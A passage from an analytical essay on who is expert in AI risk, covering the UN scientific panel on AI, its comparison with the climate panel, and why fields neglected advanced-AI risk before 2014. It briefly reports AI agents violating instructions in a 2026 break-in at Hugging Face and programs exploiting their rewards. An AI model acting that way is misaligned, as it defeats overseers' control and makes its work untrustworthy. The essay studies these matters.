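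| Social science | 2 | An economist and a researcher on children's rights online |
| Philosophy | 1 | A philosopher of technology |
| Law | 0 | |
| Other | 5 | Two physicists, a physician, a journalist and a specialist in AI governance |

Three of the 32 computer scientists are debatable cases. One also works in linguistics, one holds a joint post in public affairs, and one runs a company called CoastGIS. Reclassifying all three would still leave 29. A biography of two or three sentences may also omit a law degree. Computer science is broad, too, and several members study how people use AI or how it affects society. Even so, about four-fifths of the experts the UN chose to assess the full range of AI's effects on the world came from computer science, the field that builds AI.

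The panel's members are well equipped to judge what AI systems can do and how to test them. They know less about AI systems' aims and how to control them than one might expect of a group with 32 computer scientists. Only two members' biographies, those of Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel, mention AI safety or alignment, though Bengio also works on the subject. None mentions forecasting, so the panel has to rely on other people's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive.

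The panel has one economist to assess how firms and states will behave, and nobody whose biography mentions international relations or arms control. The ban on military subjects would keep it from assessing an arms race anyway. It has one philosopher and no risk analyst to assess how bad the outcome could be, although CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* records that the UN had asked for candidates with expertise in risk assessment. The members know much more about health care, neglected languages and the rights of children, which are important subjects but mostly outside the argument about catastrophe.

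Many of the biographies mention prizes, fellowships and citations. The UN, like Karnofsky in 2012, apparently had to accept general distinction as a partial substitute for expertise on AI risk. A Turing Award is good evidence that someone understands neural networks, but there is no prize for judging whether people will lose control of them.

### The panel's first findings

The members had three months to write their first report, with one three-day meeting and over 60 online ones. The report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), came out in July and covers seven areas, from agriculture to child safety. It represents "a broad consensus", which means no member has to agree with every point.

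On loss of control, the summary is more alarming than Bengio's other report. It warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions is accumulating. It does not mention the experts who find loss of control implausible, although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. The report's examples of questions that science cannot yet answer confidently include the effect of AI on jobs but not loss of control, so a reader could easily think that experts disagree less about loss of control than about employment.

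The panel published its first brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, and the break-in arguably met this definition while nobody knew about it. The break-in does not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control without extreme cost. A minister who reads both documents could wrongly conclude that Bengio's two panels disagree about the facts,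 when they only define the term differently.

Agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than agreement between separate bodies would normally be, because their members overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. For example, both panels warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, but governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. The UN report cites the International AI Safety Report for this.

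### The comparison with the climate panel

The UN panel aims to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is for global warming, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. The procedures differ a good deal:

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | An elected bureau of scientists, mostly from government nominees | An independent team under the chair writes; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
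| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About a year | A year |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but it makes it hard for them to disown the result afterwards. Neither AI panel has such a step. The UN cannot review or change its panel's findings, which protects the members from political pressure but also leaves governments free to ignore the findings. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from politics to be credible. He warns that institutions lose their authority when they fail to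 balance these needs.

The larger difference is in the evidence available to the panels. For its 2021 volume on physical science, the climate panel's 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications. They could compare temperature records going back to the nineteenth century with models that separate teams had built on well-tested physics. This lets them give fixed meanings to words such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. The UN's first AI report has 386 references, many of them preprints. The International AI Safety Report relied for probabilities on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, so its probabilities come partly from the tournaments, whose disagreements remain unresolved.

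Much of the evidence also comes from the companies being assessed. The UN report describes how developers hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, and adds that nobody outside verifies those thresholds. The six documents cited in that passage all come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Such documents are good evidence of what a company's policy is, but not of whether it works. The panel acknowledges that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

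A panel can still separate what researchers have observed from what they extrapolate, identify the assumptions behind a disagreement, and list the evidence that only companies hold. It can also move faster than the climate panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued two updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* within two months, a *First Key Update* on new capabilities in October 2025 and a *Second Key Update* on safeguards in November. But a panel that reviews literature cannot supply experiments that nobody has run or published. If it rated loss of control "likely" on a scale like the climate panel's, it would be reporting its members' opinions, much as a poll does.

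### Who should define safety

Four months before the Bletchley summit, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to how governments were approaching the subject. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) noted that AI companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda of AI safety could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, summarises this approach as studying AI as part of the larger social systems in which people use it.

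Their argument affects who should sit on a panel. If safety means that a model obeys its developer, machine-learning researchers are the obvious experts, but an obedient model can still do great harm when a company or government uses it to gain power or profit at other people's expense. Judging that danger takes knowledge of institutions, which social scientists and lawyers are more likely to have. The argument applies to catastrophic risks as much as to present harms, because firms and states decide what gets built and how carefully.

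The opposite complaint is that a broad definition weakens technical work. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky's view that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Albergotti compares the broad definition to asking the US workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He argues that the people who try to prevent a nuclear disaster should probably not also oversee the diversity of AI-generated images. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithms had always been broad, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it.

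Yudkowsky and Albergotti were discussing a term, but their reasoning also applies to panels, since members who must cover farming and child safety have less time for loss of control. The two panels have partly dealt with this by dividing the work. In 2026 the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to focus on risks from the most capable systems, and it refers readers to the UN panel for wider concerns. Nelson is a senior adviser to the report, even though much of its secretariat comes from the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The UN panel has plenty of computer scientists, but few who specialise in the danger that worries Yudkowsky.

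Some critics think the UN panel is an example of what Lazar and Nelson warned about. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, similarly argue that the brief on Hugging Face treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary liability law. The panel partly answers them in its press release, where it names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson but calls the agents' own goals the graver concern. Both readings of the break-in can be true, because a company may be liable for releasing something it does not understand. Lawyers are needed to decide how far it is liable, and no panel member's biography mentions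 legal training.

The most consequential objection came from the United States, which asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members in February 2026, although the General Assembly had created the panel by consensus. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, also reports an objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The 2026 International AI Safety Report does not name the United States among the countries that nominated advisers. The UN usually replies that the panel sets no rules and that its members, two of whom are American, do not represent governments. This addresses the fear of regulation but not the belief that the UN should stay out of AI.

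According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and its institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable models of 2025. Most of the unpublished evidence the panel needs therefore belongs to companies subject to American law. The panel has no power to demand this evidence, and the US government, which is best placed to do so, has shown little enthusiasm for the panel.

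## Why no field took the problem up in the early 2010s

The table applies the four tests of expertise to the fields a minister might have consulted around 2012 and to AI safety research in 2026.

| Test | Computer science, 2012 | Philosophy, 2012 | Policy studies and risk analysis, 2012 | AI safety research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its training cover the problem? | What machines can do, but not politics or values | Concepts, arguments and values, but not engineering or forecasting | Institutions, costs and familiar hazards, but not the technology | How AI models misbehave, but much less about firms and states |
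| Do its members get feedback? | On whether programs work, but not on controlling superhuman ones | On errors of logic, but not on probabilities | On floods and reactors, but not on AI | Quickly on existing models, but not on far more capable ones |
| Do enough people study it to correct one another? | No | No | No | Yes for existing models, less clearly for loss of control |
| Can outsiders check who is competent? | For building AI, but not for judging its dangers | For reasoning, but not for forecasting | For insurance and engineering, but not for AI | Partly, from published experiments |

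In 2012 each of the three older fields knew something useful, but none had enough people working on the problem to catch mistakes. This shortage needs more explanation than the other failures do, because any large field could have spared fifty people, while nobody could get feedback on machines that did not exist.

Computer science began to take up the problem between 2014 and 2016, the years of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, the first large grants and the first list of concrete safety problems. This timing helps test explanations of the earlier neglect, because anything that discouraged researchers as strongly in 2016 as in 2010 can't be the main reason for it.

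### A mixture of technical and social questions

Karnofsky thought the risks had no experts partly because they combined technical and social considerations. Andrew Abbott's *The system of professions* (1988), a classic work of sociology, suggests how this combination could discourage people from taking them up. It describes professions as competing for jurisdiction, or recognised control, over problems they can solve. A profession guards its problems because they bring it work and standing. In 2012 the danger from advanced AI brought no profession any clients, and none could have solved it alone, so none had much reason to compete for it. Computer scientists could leave the politics to political scientists, who could wait until there was something to regulate.

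But a field does sometimes take up a mixed problem. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at several young fields, chosen partly because they resembled research on AI risk. Muehlhauser had led MIRI and by then worked for Karnofsky's organisation. He studied bioethics most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, then raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers worked on these questions full time and began to call themselves bioethicists. When government commissions and courts wanted advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were the obvious people to ask.

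The change was fast. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% required one by 1984. In Europe, where medical societies had kept control of the subject, bioethicists remained secondary.

Bioethics combined medicine, law, philosophy and religion, so a field can form from several disciplines. But patients, judges and hospital committees needed answers from bioethicists at once, while nobody in 2012 needed an immediate answer about superintelligence.

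The timing also counts against this explanation, because the problem mixed technical and political questions just as much in 2016 as in 2010. The mixture does help to explain which part computer scientists took up. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) listed problems that a programmer could study without knowing anything about governments. The mixture also helps to explain why AI safety researchers still know much more about models than about the companies and states that use them.

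### Nothing to experiment on

Karnofsky's second reason was the lack of a near-term problem. If researchers were held back because they had nothing to test, they should have begun work when suitable systems appeared. The boat-racing program of 2016 seems consistent with this.

But suitable systems had long existed. In 1998 the researchers Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start and collected the reward on each lap. They corrected the reward and went on with their work. When the boat did much the same in 2016, researchers saw it as a small version of a dangerous failure.

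Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups think would bring broad benefits, but that others leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes this from research that cannot be done. One of its cases is a dispute over industrial chemicals that contain chlorine, which regulators in the United States and Canada tested one at a time. Campaigners argued that nobody could ever finish testing tens of thousands of chemicals and by-products this way, and that calls for more tests only sustained a system that was bound to fail.

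In 2012, researchers could not experiment on a superintelligence, but they could have experimented on programs that exploit their rewards and had not done so. Frickel and colleagues also suggest that undone research can go unnoticed until somebody challenges the usual approach. The bicycle example fits this, because a researcher who had never come across Omohundro's or Yudkowsky's argument would have seen it as simply a bug.

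### The AI winters

Computer scientists had a reason to avoid the subject even if it interested them. Warning about superhuman machines meant predicting that they were coming, and the field had suffered for such predictions.

The best-documented case is from Britain, where the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research in the early 1970s. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view to help it decide which applications to support. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

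The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and replies from several scientists. Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work: advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and the building of general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He thought that automation and models of the nervous system had produced respectable but disappointing results. Progress on robots was so poor, in his view, that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field. He wrote that researchers had entered the field with high hopes and that public claims had gone even further, so the "lamentable failure of such inflated predictions" had added to their embarrassment.

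Lighthill blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible plans of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on television, later wrote that AI researchers had known about the problem from the beginning.

The overview that accompanies the archived Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. Wikipedia's *AI winter* describes a complete dismantling of AI research in England, but adds that work continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 through Alvey, a £350 million government programme.

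The Lighthill report may have been a result of lost confidence as well as a cause. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his survey was supposed to be independent. Agar also traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. By that standard, research on the dangers of machines that nobody could build would have fared even worse than the research Lighthill criticized.

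Donald Michie at Edinburgh, who had polled computer scientists about a machine takeover in 1972, was among those who lost most. In a letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote approvingly that the main AI work at Edinburgh had gone on well while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Nothing suggests that Michie's question about a takeover contributed to this, but a younger researcher could easily conclude that large claims about machine intelligence were bad for a career.

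Frickel and colleagues report interviews that Joanna Kempner and others held with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they considered off limits. Formal rules explained only some of these limits. More often, the researchers had seen a colleague get into trouble and taken it as a warning. The study did not cover AI, but the interviews show how researchers can come to avoid a subject even when nobody has banned it or cut its funding.

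A second collapse reinforced the lesson. At AAAI's conference in 1984, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that pessimism could spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped. They called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that atmospheric scientists had described the year before. In 1987 the billion-dollar AI industry began to fail. People who started doctorates that year were in their mid-forties by 2010, about the age at which academics run departments and join panels. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) compares the dispute over Lighthill with today's argument about whether AI is a real technological leap or a financial bubble.

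If researchers kept quiet because they feared for their reputations, opinion should have changed quickly once respected people spoke up and the field's predictions stopped looking foolish. Both happened by 2015, and thousands of people then signed an open letter within months. But the letter was so broad that we can't tell from it how many signers had been hiding their concern.

Fear left over from the AI winters explains at most part of the silence about the risks of advanced AI in one field, AI research. Researchers who found much of *Superintelligence* new can't have been suppressing an opinion about it. Philosophers, lawyers and risk analysts had never been through an AI winter, and most of them ignored the subject too.

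### Careers, journals and grants

Universities gave people in every field a reason to work on something other than the risks of advanced AI. Abbott argued in later work that academics do best with knowledge they can carry from one problem to another. A statistician who improves a general method can publish it in many places and teach it to students who will use it on many different problems. Someone who specializes in a single hypothetical disaster has fewer journals to publish in and fewer departments to apply to.

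If lack of funding was the main obstacle, every field should have neglected the problem, and money should have ended that neglect. The evidence for both is good. The Oxford institute had to take on less relevant research to pay its staff. When the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2015, nearly 300 teams applied. Some had probably relabeled existing research, but the response suggests that many researchers were willing to do this work if it was funded.

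Money has also built other fields. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s played a major part in transforming American medical ethics. He found that people trying to build fields have usually tried the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and research centres, and that these methods often work.

His account of law and economics, the field that Posner helped to found, suggests that easy results matter too, because scholars need little encouragement to join a field that offers them. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago's law school, recalled writing articles that a major law review accepted within four days of his having the idea. He said he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

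Around 2012, the risks of AI offered academics hardly any problems they could expect to solve and publish on. The theoretical problems were difficult, and journals had few reviewers who could recognise a good answer. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave doctoral students research problems they could finish and publish, which may have helped the field as much as grants did.

The grants came too late to have started the change. Both *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference came before Elon Musk's $10 million donation. Donors gave because some people had already changed their minds, and the money then allowed many more people to act on their opinions.

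### Advocates outside the universities

Researchers might also have ignored the argument because of who was making it. If so, a respected academic making the same argument should have had a better reception, and this is close to what happened in 2014. Karnofsky recalls in his account for Open Philanthropy that he skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. MIRI had been making the case "without much success", but Bostrom was an Oxford professor writing for Oxford University Press, and AI researchers paid attention.

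In earlier years, Karnofsky had the impression that MIRI's staff thought they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well ahead of any other group. AI researchers would have found it difficult to take advice from a tiny institute with that ambition.

Muehlhauser describes two other young fields that antagonised scientists in neighbouring fields and hardly grew: cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of the neighbouring scientists, who then shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists from joining. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have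 failed to grow simply because their central claims were doubtful.

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offer four propositions about when such movements appear and succeed. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes them in an interview he did for MIRI in the same month that *Superintelligence* came out, so the institute was studying how outsiders get accepted. All four describe the change after 2014 fairly well:

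| Proposition | AI safety in 2012 | AI safety in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| High-status researchers have complaints about their field's direction | Few did so in public | Stuart Russell led the criticism |
| The movement has money, jobs and prestige | About twenty people could make a living from it | Musk and Open Philanthropy were paying for research |
| It has places to meet possible recruits | Mostly websites and its own conferences | A centre at Berkeley and the main AI conferences |
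| It describes its ideas in terms that the field already cares about | "Friendly AI" | "Robust and beneficial" AI, and bugs in reward functions |

*New academic fields as social movements* likewise finds that newcomers win acceptance partly by persuasion and partly by adopting the norms and style of neighbouring fields. The change of vocabulary in the bottom row is a good example.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not enough, because the ideas that succeed have champions who build networks and alliances. A false idea could succeed in the same way. AI safety's obscurity before 2014 and its growth after 2015 are therefore both weak evidence about whether the argument for concern is right.

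Chalmers's paper and the leading AI textbook had already presented the argument to academics, but they had far less effect than Bostrom's book. Bostrom wrote about the argument at greater length and focused on the risk, but he also published two years after neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by large margins.

### A reasonable judgment that it was too early

Sceptics can explain why researchers didn't work on the problem without supposing that anything went wrong. Researchers have limited time and should spend it where they can make progress, and in 2010 nobody knew what form advanced AI would take. MIRI's theorists spent much of their effort on programs that rewrite their own code while keeping their goals fixed. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and few of those early theorems apply to them. A computer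 scientist who ignored the subject in 2010 and took it up in 2016 may have lost very little.

On this view, interest should have risen as AI improved, and the timing fits this explanation better than any other. Selman also attributed the change to faster progress.

The 2009 panel did, however, sometimes recommend research on a danger before it appeared. Horvitz and Selman wanted work on defences against malicious software that uses AI "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The panel applied a stricter standard to the loss of control. This may have been justified because security researchers already knew how viruses worked and could start at once, but the interim report doesn't give that reason.

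Researchers' own estimates of the risk are also a good reason to think someone should have started work on the problem. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, even the most-cited AI authors reported a risk easily large enough to justify the hundred thinkers Chalmers had asked for. That would have been 1% of a discipline with 10,000 researchers.

Even if it was too early to solve the problem, it was not too early to examine the argument that it existed. A dozen competent people could have written a serious criticism of Omohundro's argument in a few months, without any new technology, and if the argument was bad, they would have saved others a good deal of trouble. Karnofsky looked for such a criticism for years and found nothing that satisfied him. Some researchers no doubt did judge that it was too early, but most people in the relevant fields had not encountered the argument and so had not judged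 it.

### Asteroids and nuclear winter

Asteroid impacts and nuclear winter help to separate these explanations. Both involved several disciplines, and neither had caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists took up each one within a few years.

People had suggested long before 1980 that an impact killed the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist M. W. de Laubenfels proposed it in 1956. In 1973 Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Nature* that collisions with comets had ended several geological periods. Few scientists followed up either suggestion.

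In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published measurements of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs disappeared. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but reaches the ground steadily in dust from space, so they had planned to use it to work out how long the clay took to form. But they found about 30 times the normal level in Italy and 160 times in Denmark. They calculated from this that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had struck the Earth.

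Any laboratory with the right equipment could look for the same metal in rocks of the same age, and many soon found it. NASA held a workshop on the danger from asteroids in 1981. Many palaeontologists resisted the theory for years, but they were arguing about evidence. In 1991, geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

Nuclear winter followed a similar course. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues examined the effect with models they had developed to study volcanic eruptions. In many of their simulated wars, temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. By 1985 about 300 scientists had contributed to an international assessment. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed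 climate model to argue that the cooling would be much milder.

Sagan described the nuclear winter findings in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, two months before they appeared in a scientific journal. This annoyed some scientists, just as cryonicists had angered researchers in neighbouring fields by seeking publicity first, but scientists could rerun Sagan's calculations and did.

| | Asteroid impact, 1980 | Nuclear winter, 1983 | Advanced AI, 2010 |
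|---|---|---|---|
| Did it involve several disciplines? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Had it caused a global catastrophe in recorded history? | No | No | No |
| Did it have a famous academic advocate? | Luis Alvarez | Carl Sagan | David Chalmers |
| Did the source of the danger already exist? | Yes | Yes, in tens of thousands of warheads | No |
| Was there a striking result that specialists could check? | The iridium | The fall in temperature | None |

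All three problems span several disciplines and lack a precedent (the top two rows), so neither feature is enough to keep scientists away. A famous author is not enough to attract them, as the reception of Urey in 1973 and Chalmers in 2010 shows. AI differs from the other two problems in the bottom two rows.

A result that specialists can check also removes several of the other obstacles. A geochemist could publish a new iridium measurement in an ordinary journal without risking ridicule or needing an opinion on the end of civilisation. Physicists, geologists and astronomers could each work on their own part of the problem, because all their results had to fit the evidence from the same rocks.

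The success of neural networks after 2012 showed that AI was progressing faster than most researchers had expected, but it revealed nothing new about what harm advanced AI might do. This may be why many researchers agreed in 2015 that safety deserved work but still disagreed about whether there was any danger of catastrophe. Later experiments on reward hacking produced results about misbehaviour that anyone could check, but researchers still have nothing like a climate model to connect a misbehaving program with a global disaster.

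The comparison can't rule out the sceptics' explanation. Asteroids and warheads, unlike advanced AI, already existed, so nobody could say in 1980 or 1983 that it was too early to study them. The two cases are also a small and favourable sample, because both were successes in the physical sciences, where theories are unusually good. The lack of a striking result and the distance of the danger probably both mattered a lot, and progress in machine learning produced striking results and brought the danger closer at about the same time.

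Even with more progress, somebody would still have had to recognise what a result meant. The Alvarez group found its iridium while trying to measure something else, and saw its importance because a physicist, a geologist and two chemists were working on the same clay. Randløv and Alstrøm found a small example of reward hacking in 1998 while training a program to ride a bicycle, but the people who worried about machines with the wrong goals did not train such programs, and hardly anyone who did had heard of the worry. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came from people who knew both the worry and the technical work. Dario Amodei, one of its lead authors, had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011.
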